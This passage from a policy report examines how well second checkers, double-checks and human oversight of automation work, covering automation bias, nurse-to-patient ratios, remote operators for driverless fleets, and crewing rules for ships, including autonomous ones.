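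Those estimates are probably higher than typical, because in every example at least one student had failed both steps. Each estimate also rests on only 12 to 16 students and concerns successive actions by the same person rather than one person checking another's work. The formulas are therefore better for showing how quickly dependence reduces the benefit of a second person than for predicting how many faults a real pair will miss.

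### What makes two people err together

Swain and Guttmann expected more dependence between tasks that are close together in space or time, or that serve the same function. Two people reading one screen are close in both space and time, and a misleading display will mislead both. Yang and Park's early results fit this expectation, with estimated dependence about 26 percentage points lower when a student's two steps used different parts of the display.

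Shared training can have the same effect, as it did for the crew at the Robinson nuclear plant who misread a rapidly cooling reactor. The NRC's guidance attributes dependence between larger actions to mindset, a wrong understanding of the situation that persists from one action to the next. New information from any source can correct that misunderstanding, so a colleague who reads a separate instrument may help more than one who rereads the same dial.

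Trust also raises dependence between the checker and the operator. The NRC's example is a pair who know and trust each other and do not use a form for the check. Trusting a good colleague saves time and is usually right, so it is hard to stop when the colleague is wrong.

Differences in rank can keep an error from being corrected even after the second person has spotted it, if a junior colleague says nothing or a senior one ignores the warning. Airlines adopted crew resource management, a form of teamwork training, after accidents in which investigators found the crew at fault. Shively, Lachter and colleagues explain that it teaches pilots to seek and use their colleagues' opinions. In *Human Error and Group Work*, Johnson quotes research in which captains whose crews made fewer errors voiced more of their plans and asked for more information. This does not prove that talking prevents errors,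 since better crews may simply talk more, but a co-pilot can hardly correct a plan that the captain has not mentioned.

### Watching a system that rarely fails

The second person often has to watch a process continuously instead of checking a finished result, and their attention fades. The NRC says performance typically drops after about 30 minutes of monitoring. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour.

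An automatic aid that is usually right makes people even less watchful. In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment for NASA in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events they needed to respond to, but it failed to announce six of 100. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

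The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed 3.92 of them on average, even though the experimenters had told them that the gauges and map were always right and the aid could be wrong. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An organisation that looked only at the average would keep the aid and might not notice how poorly people were checking it.

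Two people can stop paying attention at the same time. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air flight 182 in Indonesia. The system that controls engine thrust malfunctioned, and the pilots did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. Htin attributes the lapse to the system's usual reliability. If that is right, both pilots had the same reason to relax.

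### Two people watching the same aid

Skitka next used the flying task to compare 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. In each pair, the pilot flew and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch for events while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong instructions.

Pairs did no better than individuals on either type of error. Across the experiment, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. If two students had each missed events at that rate independently, a pair would have missed only about 0.6 events. An experiment of this size would probably have detected a difference that large, so the result suggests that the students in each pair were far from independent.

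One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort in a group than alone. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes. Groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone.

The co-pilots were undergraduates who had arithmetic to do and looked at the same screen as the pilot, so the experiment does not rule out that trained crews benefit from a second person. A companion study found that professional pilots in two-person crews also relied too much on automation, but it included no lone pilots for comparison.

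Skitka also tested three kinds of training. Students who learned about automation bias followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no significant difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen. None of these measures reduced the number of events that students missed when the aid was silent, probably because there was no instruction to verify.

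Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making airline pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt personally accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this link only afterwards, and such pilots may simply have been more careful people. The link is weak support for a rule that makes a named person responsible and expects that person to become vigilant.

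Pilots' predictions of their own behavior are also unreliable. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) describes simulator research in which pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, after saying they would not.

### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk medicine before one of them gives it to a patient. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (Koyama and colleagues, 2020) found too little evidence to say that double checking leads to fewer errors than a single check.

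*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) reports observations of 298 nurses giving more than 5,000 doses in an Australian children's hospital. Where the rules required a double check, only about 1 per cent of doses got an independent one. In more than 90 per cent of cases, one nurse first told the other something that could influence the second nurse's answer, such as the dose she had worked out.

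These mandatory checks were not significantly linked to fewer errors, but almost every dose got some kind of double check, so there were few unchecked doses for comparison. Errors were rarer and less serious when nurses double-checked medicines voluntarily, though those nurses may have been more careful in general or had more time. Still, the results suggest that a hospital can comply almost perfectly with a two-person rule while almost never getting the independent check that justifies the rule.

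A small randomised trial found more benefit from double checking. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors* (2018), Douglass and colleagues asked 43 pairs of nurses to treat a simulated patient and planted two errors. Nine per cent of nurses making a single check noticed that the dose was wrong for the patient's weight, compared with 33 per cent of those making a double check. For a wrong vial, the figures were 54 and 100 per cent.

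Those gains are larger than would be expected if the two nurses had checked independently. Two independent nurses would catch the dose error about 17 per cent of the time and the wrong vial about 79 per cent of the time. Talking to a colleague may have prompted some nurses to redo the calculation, but with so few pairs, chance could also explain the difference. In both groups, most nurses missed the dose error, which they could find only by recalculating the dose, whereas the wrong vial was easier to catch because they could read the label.

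### People checking AI output

A person checking software may also be more likely to make a mistake if the software has already made it. Stein summarises a randomised study in which clinicians in 13 American states diagnosed written cases. Compared with their accuracy when working alone, the clinicians' accuracy rose by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points with accurate AI and fell by 11.3 points with systematically biased AI. If those figures held elsewhere, the AI would have to be accurate roughly three or four times as often as it was biased for the gains to offset the losses.

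Showing clinicians an explanation of the AI's reasoning barely helped. Their accuracy was still 9.1 points below what they achieved without AI, and the small improvement could be due to chance. In another study that Stein cites, trainee doctors' accuracy in reading electrocardiograms fell from 57 to 48 per cent when they used a system that the researchers had deliberately made inaccurate. Experts can also be misled, though generally less than novices.

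Stein writes about the review of nuclear safety documents, where staff have months instead of seconds to find a mistake. More time allows several people to check the same work, but each may assume that somebody else has looked at the AI's output. Staff who rarely review documents without AI may also lose the skill they need to notice its errors. Stein judges a review process by whether anyone will catch the AI's errors. He recommends independent verification and periodic reviews without AI, though there is little direct evidence yet from this kind of work.

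### Sagan's argument that redundancy can backfire

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra safeguards can make a dangerous system less safe. His main example was guards at nuclear sites. An additional guard might secretly help thieves and defeat the other guards' work, becoming a common cause of failure. Guards may also shirk because they expect their colleagues to do the job, and managers who feel better protected may take more risks in running the site.

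The danger from insiders grows with the number of people. If one guard in 1,000 were a traitor, a force of ten would have about a 1 per cent chance of including one, and a force of 100 about a 10 per cent chance.

A second pilot is a good safeguard overall. Each extra pilot is another person who could deliberately crash the aircraft, as the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525 did, but such crashes are extremely rare. In simulator studies, the second pilot almost always took over from a colleague who collapsed.

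Shirking has better experimental support. In Skitka's study, pairs performed no better than individuals. At Zurich, the second controller was resting in a lounge because a colleague was at work. Neither case shows that two people are worse than one. A second person who contributes nothing is dangerous mainly when managers rely on them and relax another precaution.

Regulators sometimes openly rely on a second person, as when European medical standards allow pilots a higher risk of incapacitation because a second pilot is present. This is defensible because researchers have measured how often second pilots take over. Air traffic controllers in Washington relied on pilots to avoid one another by sight, but that trust proved misplaced.

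In some cases, a second person has also clearly helped. The JetBlue first officer helped when the captain was incoherent, which was an obvious failure. In the European simulator trials, a colleague who had not taken part in the original choice of airport returned and helped correct it. Sagan's argument is a good reason to doubt that each extra person makes a system safer, but it does not show that a second person usually does harm.

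### Green's criticism of human oversight rules

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, raised a similar doubt about laws on government software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that called for human oversight and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed software, because officials can point to the person overseeing it, who then takes the blame for its mistakes.

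Green wanted to reverse the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public could then review the plan.

Htin makes the same point about blame, noting that after the Tempe crash the test driver was charged with negligent homicide while Uber settled with the victim's family. But Htin would keep the human role and redesign it. For example, a judge using software that predicts reoffending might have to record a view of the case before seeing the software's score. If the two disagreed, the system would prompt the judge to reconcile them. This reduces the judge's dependence on the score, but the benefit would be lost if the judge always gave way to the score when they disagreed.

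Gaube and colleagues, who cite Green, accept that effective oversight is sometimes impossible. They propose dividing the work so that nobody has to catch every error. A radiologist might correct individual AI reports while a developer checks whether the software's accuracy declines over many weeks. The developer sees different evidence and is less likely to repeat the radiologist's mistakes. However, the developer can see a pattern across hundreds of cases only after some of the errors have reached patients.

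Green's demand for evidence is reasonable where errors are frequent enough to measure, as in breast screening, but harder to meet for train crews or reactor operators. His criticism is strongest when an agency uses a human check to justify software that would otherwise be too unreliable to use. It is weaker when the software would be used anyway, because even an imperfect check may prevent some harm.

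### Where a second checker adds most

A second checker has more to catch when the first misses more faults. If each misses one fault in ten and their dependence is moderate, the second catches about 77 of every 1,000 faults. If each misses one in 10,000, the second catches fewer than one of every 10,000 faults and will spend years finding nothing. Planting test errors gives the second checker something to find and shows the employer whether they are still looking. Airport security services do this by adding images of weapons to luggage scans.

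The second person also needs to reach an answer before hearing the first one's. A nurse who calculates a dose from the prescription can catch an arithmetic mistake that a nurse who is asked "five millilitres, agreed?" will probably miss. Separate instruments, different training or separate rooms can make the two people's checks more independent, but each makes it harder for them to work as a team.

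Catching an error helps only if the second person has the time and authority to act on it. Two nurses can put a syringe down and start again, but a passenger in a fast car may have only a second or two. Spending the money on a physical barrier or a better display may be more useful than paying a second person when the check has to be that quick or both people must rely on the same faulty display.

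## How many patients, vehicles or systems one person can look after

Two pilots share one aircraft, but a hospital nurse looks after several patients at once, and a remote assistant may be responsible for dozens of driverless cars. When one worker covers several people or machines, a staffing rule has to limit how many. Nursing has the best evidence, because hospitals treat enough patients for researchers to compare deaths before and after a nurse-to-patient ratio takes effect.

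### California's limits on nurses' workloads

During the 1990s the California Nurses Association, a union, campaigned for a legal limit on the number of patients per nurse. It argued that hospitals' staff cuts were harming patients, and a limit would also protect its members' jobs and working conditions. In 1999 California became the first state to pass such a law. The limits took effect on 1 January 2004, according to the amendment history in the California Code of Regulations' *Section 70217*.

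In California, each type of hospital ward has its own nurse-to-patient ratio. Intensive care needs at least one nurse for every two patients. The California Department of Public Health's *AFL 08-07*, a letter to hospitals, explains that the limit on general medical and surgical wards fell from six patients per nurse to five in January 2005. Hospitals must work out for themselves which category a rehabilitation ward belongs to.

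The ratios apply "at all times". According to *Did You Know That California Law Sets Nurse-to-Patient Ratio Requirements for Hospitals* (2018), a page from the nurses' union SEIU 121RN, this includes lunch breaks, when many hospitals fall short. If two nurses have five patients each, neither can cover for the other, so the hospital needs someone else to relieve them. Managers count towards the ratio only while they are caring for patients.

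Hospitals must also assess how much care individual patients need, and add nurses if the minimum is too low. The assessment includes how ill patients are and how well they can look after themselves, according to the California Hospital Association's *FAQs for Hospitals Facing Critical Staffing Shortages* (2022).

The state health department enforces the ratios. It can fine a hospital $15,000 for a first violation and $30,000 for each later one, according to the California Hospital Association's (2025) summary of draft rules that would extend ratios to psychiatric hospitals. These fines are much larger than a nurse's pay for one shift, but they deter a hospital only if it expects inspectors to find the violation. Hospitals have no general duty to report nurse shortages, although they must report urgent ones that follow a sudden rise in absences or resignations.

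Hospitals do not always comply with a legal ratio. South Korea also has one, and 32 per cent of the hospitals studied in *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality* did not meet it.

### The Queensland comparison

On 1 July 2016 the Australian state of Queensland introduced minimum nurse-to-patient ratios on acute adult wards in 27 public hospitals, after a campaign by its nurses' union. Each ward must average at least one nurse for every four patients by day and one for every seven at night. Because the ratio is a ward average rather than a limit for each nurse, one nurse can take five patients by day if a colleague has three.

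*Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared these hospitals with 28 others that treated similar patients but had no ratios. The study linked hospital and death records for 231,902 patients before the change and 257,253 patients two years after it, and surveyed about 17,000 nurses.

Before minimum nurse-to-patient ratios took effect in some hospitals, workloads ranged from three patients per nurse to ten, according to QUT's *Minimum nurse-to-patient ratios policy saves lives and lowers costs*, a press release from one of the universities involved in the research. The average then fell by nearly one patient per nurse in those hospitals and stayed the same in the others.

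A patient's odds of dying within 30 days fell by 11 per cent in the hospitals with ratios and rose by 7 per cent in the comparison hospitals, although the rise could be due to chance. The plausible ranges for the two changes do not overlap, so the hospitals with ratios very probably did better. The odds of readmission within a week rose by 6 per cent in the comparison hospitals and did not change in the others. Hospital stays became shorter in both groups, but more so in the hospitals with ratios.

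*RN4CAST Australia*, a presentation of the results by Aiken, McHugh and colleagues (2021), estimated that the nurse-to-patient ratios prevented 145 deaths and 255 readmissions and saved 29,222 days in hospital. India Med Today's *More nurses lead to fewer patient deaths, readmissions* put the cost of the 167 extra staff at about A$33 million over two years. QUT put the savings at about A$70 million.

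Nearly all of that saving came from shorter stays. *Queenslanders get good news for Xmas*, a statement from the nurses' union QNMU, values the hospital days saved at A$54 million to A$81 million and the readmissions avoided at A$2.4 million at most. A freed bed is worth that much only if the hospital puts another patient in it or stops paying to staff it, so the benefit may be extra treatment rather than a smaller budget.

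### How much the hospital evidence proves

Most earlier evidence was weaker. The overview *Consensus Development Project (CDP)* describes a review of 35 studies, almost all of which compared staffing and outcomes at a single point in time. Hospitals with more nurses may also have better equipment or healthier patients, and such studies cannot fully separate these differences from the effect of staffing. An expert quoted by Medical Brief called the Queensland research the first large study to follow the effects of a mandatory minimum as it came into force.

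But the government did not assign ratios to hospitals at random, and other things may have changed in those hospitals at the same time. The researchers measured workloads by surveying nurses, and 32 per cent replied before the change and 27 per cent after it. Only 36 of the 55 hospitals had enough replies for reliable figures. Queensland's health department paid for part of the study, though the researchers take sole responsibility for the findings.

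The study's figures also suggest that lighter workloads do not explain the whole improvement. McHugh and colleagues linked each reduction of one patient per nurse to 7 per cent lower odds of death. Workloads fell by a little under one patient per nurse, so the odds of death in the two groups of hospitals should have diverged by about 7 per cent, but they diverged by about 17 per cent. Chance may account for some of the difference, because the true effect of one fewer patient could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 14 per cent. Even with these doubts, this evidence is far better than any available for the size of a train crew.

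The main objection to a fixed ratio is that patients need different amounts of care. *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, a study of 183,085 patients in eight Catalan hospitals, compared staffing with patients' assessed needs. On average, patients needed 4.5 hours of nursing a day and nurses were available for 2.6. One nurse for every five patients provides 4.8 hours per patient a day, slightly above the average need, but a ward full of very sick patients could meet that ratio and still be badly short of nurses.

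In the Catalan study, patients who received more than 90 per cent of the nursing they needed were 59 per cent less likely to die in hospital. This study also made its comparison at a single point in time, and it probably overstates the effect of adding nurses.

Ratios can also cause harms that are hard to see in studies of hospital patients. A hospital might pay for more nurses by dismissing the assistants who help them. If it can't find enough nurses, it has to close beds or break the law, and the people waiting for those beds aren't in its patient records. California's two-part rule deals with the first objection quite well, because inspectors can easily check the minimum, and the assessment of individual needs covers wards where the minimum is too low.

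### Fan-out

For machines that sometimes need help, a simple calculation gives an upper limit on how many one person can handle. Robotics researchers call this limit the fan-out:

fan-out = (time a machine runs unattended ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

Suppose a delivery robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. While an operator helps one robot, nine others can keep running, so the fan-out is ten.

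The formula assumes that only one robot needs help at a time and that the operator never rests. It also leaves out the time the operator needs to understand each new situation. If that takes 30 seconds before each one-minute intervention, the fan-out falls from ten to seven.

Fan-out also explains why remote driving saves less labour than remote assistance. A remote driver is busy for the whole trip and can change vehicles only when the current one is parked. In *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023), 125 simulated remote drivers did the work of 250 truck drivers by switching trucks between trips. With remote assistance, a car that drives itself for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of advice has a fan-out of 60.

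### Requests, minutes and queues

Queueing theory is the usual tool when a team shares requests that arrive at random, and companies use it to staff call centres. The workload is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the time each one takes.

To illustrate with invented request rates, suppose each car in a driverless fleet of 3,000, about the size of Waymo's, asks for help once an hour and each request takes one minute. The fleet then creates 3,000 minutes of work an hour, enough to keep 50 people continuously busy. Exactly 50 people could not keep up, because requests sometimes bunch together and staff can't make up for time they spent idle. By the Erlang C formula, which is standard for call centres, nearly four in ten requests would have to wait with 55 people on duty, and about one in 200 would with 70.

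If each car asked for help four times an hour, the fleet would make 12,000 requests an hour and need 200 people to answer them. A team of 70 can answer only 4,200, so a queue would form. It would eventually level off, because a car that has stopped to wait makes no new requests. About 1,050 cars would then be moving, while the other 1,950 or so waited or received help. The ratio of staff to cars would be the same as on the quiet day.

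Goodall (2020), in *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, used this method to estimate how many remote operators the United States would need if every car were automated. He assumed that each request took five minutes and that cars needed help as often as Waymo's test cars had disengaged their self-driving software. The country would need 19,072 operators at Waymo's 2018 rate of one disengagement every 397 hours, and 166,328 at its 2017 rate of one every 44 hours.

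When Goodall tightened the target failure rate from one in 100 to one in a billion, the number of operators needed rose by only 6.3 per cent, because random fluctuations largely cancel out in such a big pool. Staffing therefore depends mainly on how often requests for help come in from cars and how long each one takes.

A one-to-five ratio, like the one legislators removed from SB 1246, would require 600 people on duty for the illustrative fleet. Goodall assumed 12-hour shifts, with four days on and four days off, so each post requires four employees and the company would need 2,400 in total. The table compares this with a team of 70.

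| Situation | 70 people on duty | 600 people on duty |
|---|---|---|
| One request per car per hour, one minute each | About one request in 200 waits | Each person works 5 minutes an hour |
| Four requests per car per hour, one minute each | The queue keeps growing | Each person works 20 minutes an hour |
| All 3,000 cars stop at once, one minute each | 43 minutes to help every car | 5 minutes |
| All 3,000 cars stop at once, ten minutes each | More than 7 hours | 50 minutes |

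### When one cause stops the whole fleet

Erlang C assumes that one car's problem does not make another's more likely, which is false in a blackout like San Francisco's. Under that assumption, if an average of 50 people are busy, the number busy will usually stay between about 36 and 64, so a team of 70 seems ample.

*Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, Hampshire and Pender, 2019) shows how to staff a remote support centre when requests arrive in batches. It mainly considers a single car that sends many possible situations to many people at once, but the mathematics also applies to many cars that stop at the same time.

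Suppose the 3,000 requests an hour arrived in 30 batches of 100. They would still keep 50 people busy on average. But if the centre had enough staff to start every request immediately, the number of busy people would typically differ from that average by about 50, compared with seven when requests arrive independently. A team of 70 could not start on a whole batch at once even if everyone were free. Daw and colleagues therefore distinguish between starting part of a batch immediately and starting all of it, because the two can require very different numbers of staff.

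Goodall also tested a surge, adding a million cars to the night shift's busiest hour to simulate people fleeing an attack. More than half of requests had to wait, but only for eight seconds on average, because he assumed that each car would need help no more often than usual.

In *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, Goodall (2024) considered a worse case, in which authorities stop automated traffic across a city, for example by marking roads as closed on digital maps. If passengers could not drive the cars themselves, every car might need a remote driver at once. He estimated that 147,000 vehicles are on Boston's roads at any moment, nearly eight for each of the 19,072 operators in the country. The actual shortage would be greater because those operators work in shifts.

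A nurse-to-patient ratio requires more nurses as more patients arrive. But a ratio of staff to cars does not require extra staff in a blackout, because each car needs more help while the number of cars stays the same. California's hospital regulations also cover surges separately. According to a copy published by SafetyCulture, a software company, hospitals must have procedures for "rapid deployment of personnel" when an emergency or a run of admissions keeps nurses from attending to all their patients.

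A regulator could similarly set a time limit for helping every stopped car in a driverless fleet after a mass stoppage. The number of people needed is the number of stopped cars multiplied by the minutes each one takes, divided by the minutes allowed. To help 3,000 cars within half an hour, a company would need 100 people if each car took one minute and 1,000 if each took ten. Because the handling time affects staffing so much, the company should have to measure it in a realistic drill. It could meet the limit with trained reserves who do other work on ordinary days.

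### Watching several cars at once

Some companies may want staff to watch cars continuously instead of waiting for requests. Bogg and Birrell (2025), in *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, tested how many cars one person can watch. Earlier estimates ranged from two to 12.

*Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) describes the method in more detail. Twenty-four experienced drivers with little experience of monitoring each completed four 15-minute trials, watching three, five, seven and nine cars on a large screen. Each video showed a simulated car driving around Coventry, England. The cars stopped from time to time, often for an ordinary reason such as a traffic light, and a coloured border and a text message showed how the car's software assessed the stop. Participants had to identify the cars that were really stuck and assign them to a separate operator.

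Participants understood the situation best with five cars, and the best range overall was five to seven. With only three, they tended to micromanage and handed over cars that needed no help. The paper's abstract reports that people could manage temporary surges of up to nine cars without performing significantly worse. But Coventry University's press release *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time* (2025) states that performance "dropped considerably" at nine. The researchers did not test larger fleets, so the experiment cannot show how quickly performance declines beyond that.

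The best range is far below the fan-out. Each car had a problem that might need intervention about every ten minutes, and participants took 13 seconds on average to respond, so the fan-out formula would allow one person to oversee more than 40 cars. The formula includes no time for watching machines that are running normally, but someone who has to spot problems must watch those too.

Participants also relied on the cars' messages. They called the operator 92 per cent of the time when a car requested help, and left the car alone 94 per cent of the time when it did not. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how many cars' messages a person can follow than of how well people notice that a car's assessment of its own situation is wrong. Participants did sometimes intervene without a warning, though. An amber border normally appeared after a car had stood still for ten seconds, and when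 the researchers withheld it, participants became more likely to intervene, whether or not the car needed help.

Better displays might let one person watch more cars. More than half of the unnecessary interventions happened while passengers were getting in or out, and participants suggested adding information about passengers' movements. The way a person guides cars remotely may also matter. Colley and Rukzio (2025) compared three methods, with 23 participants handling up to four requests at once. A method that shortens each intervention would let one person help more cars, so a ratio based on one company's equipment may be wrong for another's.

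The Coventry experiment also left out much of the job. Each trial lasted 15 minutes, but according to the NRC, people's monitoring typically gets worse after 30. With five cars on the screen, a possible problem arose every two minutes on average, whereas an employee watching more reliable cars might wait for hours. Participants never had to free a stuck car themselves, calm a passenger or answer a call from the fire service.

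Waymo's assistants only answer requests, so the finding applies more directly to a company whose staff watch every car. If each person watched five to seven cars, the company would need about 430 to 600 people on duty for a fleet of 3,000, plus others to help cars that got stuck.

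## How the rules compare in origin, wording, enforcement and exceptions

Legislators and regulators have required extra people for very different reasons, and some rules are much easier to avoid than others. The table compares the main rules and adds those for merchant ships. Its "trigger" column gives the event or concern that started the rule-making, which was not necessarily an accident caused by understaffing.

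| Sector | Trigger | Form of rule | Who checks | Penalty | Route to an exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US freight trains | Lac-Mégantic derailment, 2013 | Two crew members | Federal Railroad Administration | Breach of federal law | Notice for some smaller railroads, otherwise an "as safe or safer" test |
| Airliners | No single accident | Two pilots | Aviation regulators | Breach of aviation regulations | None in use; Europe has paused work on one pilot in cruise |
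| US reactors | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Table of numbers, or the company's own analysis for new designs | NRC inspectors | Breach of the operating licence | Exemption backed by task analysis and simulator tests |
| Zurich air traffic control | Überlingen collision, 2002 | Recommended minimum of two on active duty | Swiss aviation regulator | None for a recommendation | None specified |
| California hospitals | Union campaign in the 1990s | Nurse-to-patient ratios | State health department | $15,000, then $30,000 | None for breaks; separate duties cover surges |
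| California driverless cars | Stalled cars in the way of emergency services | Response-capacity duties | Department of Motor Vehicles | Permit restrictions, and up to $10,000 per vehicle under the 2026 law | The department can lift a restriction if the company fixes the problem |
| EU face recognition | Concern about wrong matches | Two people confirm a match before anyone acts on it | Mostly national authorities | Fines | National law can exempt police and border authorities |
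| Merchant ships | Safety treaty first agreed after the *Titanic* sank | Crew set for each ship | Flag state, then port inspectors | Detention in port | Flag state approves a smaller crew |

### How a ship gets its minimum crew

The main treaty on ship safety, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), requires each government to ensure that its own ships are "sufficiently and efficiently manned", as quoted in Ship Inspection's *Does SOLAS contain any requirements for safe manning?* The treaty does not set a standard crew. The country where a ship is registered, its flag state, decides what the requirement means for each vessel, then issues a minimum safe manning document listing the crew the ship must carry.

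This is analysis-based staffing, and the shipping company proposes the crew first. Luxembourg Maritime Administration's *Circular CAM 11/2016* (2016), for example, tells companies to apply for the document and propose the numbers and ranks they consider suitable. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, publishes guidelines on what to consider, including the busiest periods of work. But the Nautical Institute's *A Rough Guide to interpreting the Principles of Safe Manning* points out that there is no mathematical formula for turning those guidelines into a number. Two flag states could therefore apply them to identical ships and approve different crews.

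Shipowners can largely choose where to register, and registries earn fees from the ships they attract. Critics, including seafarers' unions, say that flag states therefore compete by approving small crews. *A Culture of Adjustment*, by Baumler, De Klerk and colleagues, gives this some support. They interviewed 81 people, including seafarers, port inspectors, accident investigators and shipowners' representatives, and concluded that in most instances nobody follows IMO's manning principles. Such interviews can reveal a widespread problem but not why flag states allow it. They might approve small crews to win business, or because they have too few officials to question companies' proposals.

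One remedy would be a single international scale. The National Academies' *Crew Size and Maritime Safety*, an older American study, opposed this because ships and their operators vary so much. A common scale would suit some operators badly, and the National Academies expected it to "freeze innovation for others". They preferred an objective method that every flag state could use to set its own numbers and ports could use to check them. California faced a similar choice over driverless cars, but the shipping industry still has no agreed method to use instead of a number.

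### What port inspectors can and cannot do

Governments also inspect foreign ships that visit their ports. Maritime Cyprus' *IMO* (2026) calls these inspections a "second line of defence" behind the flag state. IMO's latest inspection procedures, which took effect on 1 January 2026, are not mandatory, but regional groups of port authorities use them widely.

According to the Bahamas Maritime Authority's *IMO Procedures for Port State Control 2025* (2026), these procedures now explicitly list a crew's failure to produce the manning document as a ground for detaining a ship. An inspector can also detain a ship that is short of crew, but does not have to. The detention guidelines reproduced in RISK4SEA's *PSC Guidelines for Ships’ Detention* let inspectors use professional judgement to decide whether a ship can safely make its intended voyage with a deficiency.

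Port inspectors check the crew against the document, but they do not decide whether the document requires enough people. An IMO sub-committee discussed objective criteria for assessing crew levels in July 2025 and left the procedures unchanged. According to DNV's *IMO III 11* (2025), a summary from a company that certifies ships, the sub-committee stressed that flag states, not port inspectors, set the minimum. A port can therefore hold a ship that is one officer short of an adequate required crew, but let another sail with too few people because a lax flag state approved that number.

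### Ships with a master ashore

IMO adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. It took effect on 1 July and applies to ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard (2026). Countries can choose whether to follow it. IMO expects a mandatory version by July 2030, to enter into force in January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026).

IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) does not specify a number of crew. Under the code, a company should show its flag state that the ship will be as safe as a conventional ship is expected to be. The flag state should then issue one manning document for the ship and another for the remote operations centre that controls it. A centre that runs several ships should have a document for each ship, plus a joint staffing plan approved by every flag state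 involved.

A human master should be responsible for the ship at all times, even when software is steering. The master may work ashore, but should be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be in charge at a time. Each should have time to understand the ship's situation before taking over.

Under the code, crewless ships should also help people in distress, with rescue equipment that works without a crew and a way for survivors to talk to the remote centre. Read literally, the rule about people on board would require such a ship to have a master on board once it picked up a survivor. The drafters probably had planned passengers and workers in mind, and they have time to clarify this during the trial period before the mandatory version.

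The code's chapters do not limit how many ships one master can be responsible for. Under the code, the flag state may need to review the assumptions behind its approval if a centre approved for one ship takes on a second. Remote staff should always be ready to take over from the software, which is a heavier duty than Waymo's assistants have, since they wait for a help request from a car.

The code addresses common-cause failure more directly than most staffing rules do. The risk assessment should cover foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, and an abnormal condition on more than one ship should set off an alarm. A ship that can no longer operate within its approved limits should enter a "fallback state" that its designers have planned and tested in advance. This could keep several ships safe while one remote team deals with them in turn, unless the failure has also disabled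 the fallback.

### Why staffing rules follow disasters

Political scientists have studied why, after a disaster, governments sometimes adopt ideas they had previously ignored. John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that advocates often have a solution ready before the problem that makes it popular. A crisis opens a "policy window", a short period in which they can connect the two. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland called sudden, rare and harmful events "focusing events" and found that they have more effect when an organised group is ready to use them.

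California's dispute over driverless vehicles fits this account well. Legislators passed two bills requiring a person aboard heavy autonomous trucks, and the governor vetoed both. The San Francisco blackout later gave a union its best argument for requiring a minimum number of remote staff.

A staffing rule is also quick to introduce. The NRC gave American nuclear plants about nine months after Three Mile Island to put a technical advisor on every shift, and the European recommendation to keep two people in the cockpit came three days after the Germanwings crash. Redesigning control panels or cockpit doors takes much longer. Regulators can also add a person without settling the cause of the accident, because they can nearly always imagine a colleague who would have noticed the mistake.

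That is a poor reason to conclude that a colleague would have prevented the accident, and investigators are usually more careful. But a regulator can have good reason to act on a weakness that did not cause the accident. The Lac-Mégantic derailment drew attention to Canadian railways' freedom to introduce one-person crews without official approval. That was worth correcting whether or not a second person would have stopped the train.

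Disasters explain less about what happens to a proposal once it is on the agenda. The Yale Journal on Regulation's *Eleventh Circuit Review—Reviewed* notes that the Trump administration withdrew the first American proposal on train crews. The agency revived the idea under the next president with little new evidence, so the change of administration probably mattered more than anything learned about trains.

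Other rules, such as California's nurse ratios and the European rule on face recognition, were not responses to disasters. After the Washington collision, the Federal Aviation Administration changed helicopter routes and cut arrivals instead of setting a minimum number of controllers. Anyone who looked only at sectors with staffing rules would overestimate how often accidents lead to such rules.

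### Who gains from an extra person

Unions gain members and jobs from a staffing minimum, and employers save on wages without one. Groups with these interests also fund some of the research. Two union federations paid for *Charting the distinct rights of sea workers in European waters*, a study of working time at sea by Carrera-Arce, Baumler and colleagues (2026). The ITF Seafarers' Trust, a charity linked to one of those federations, published the earlier interviews by Baumler and colleagues.

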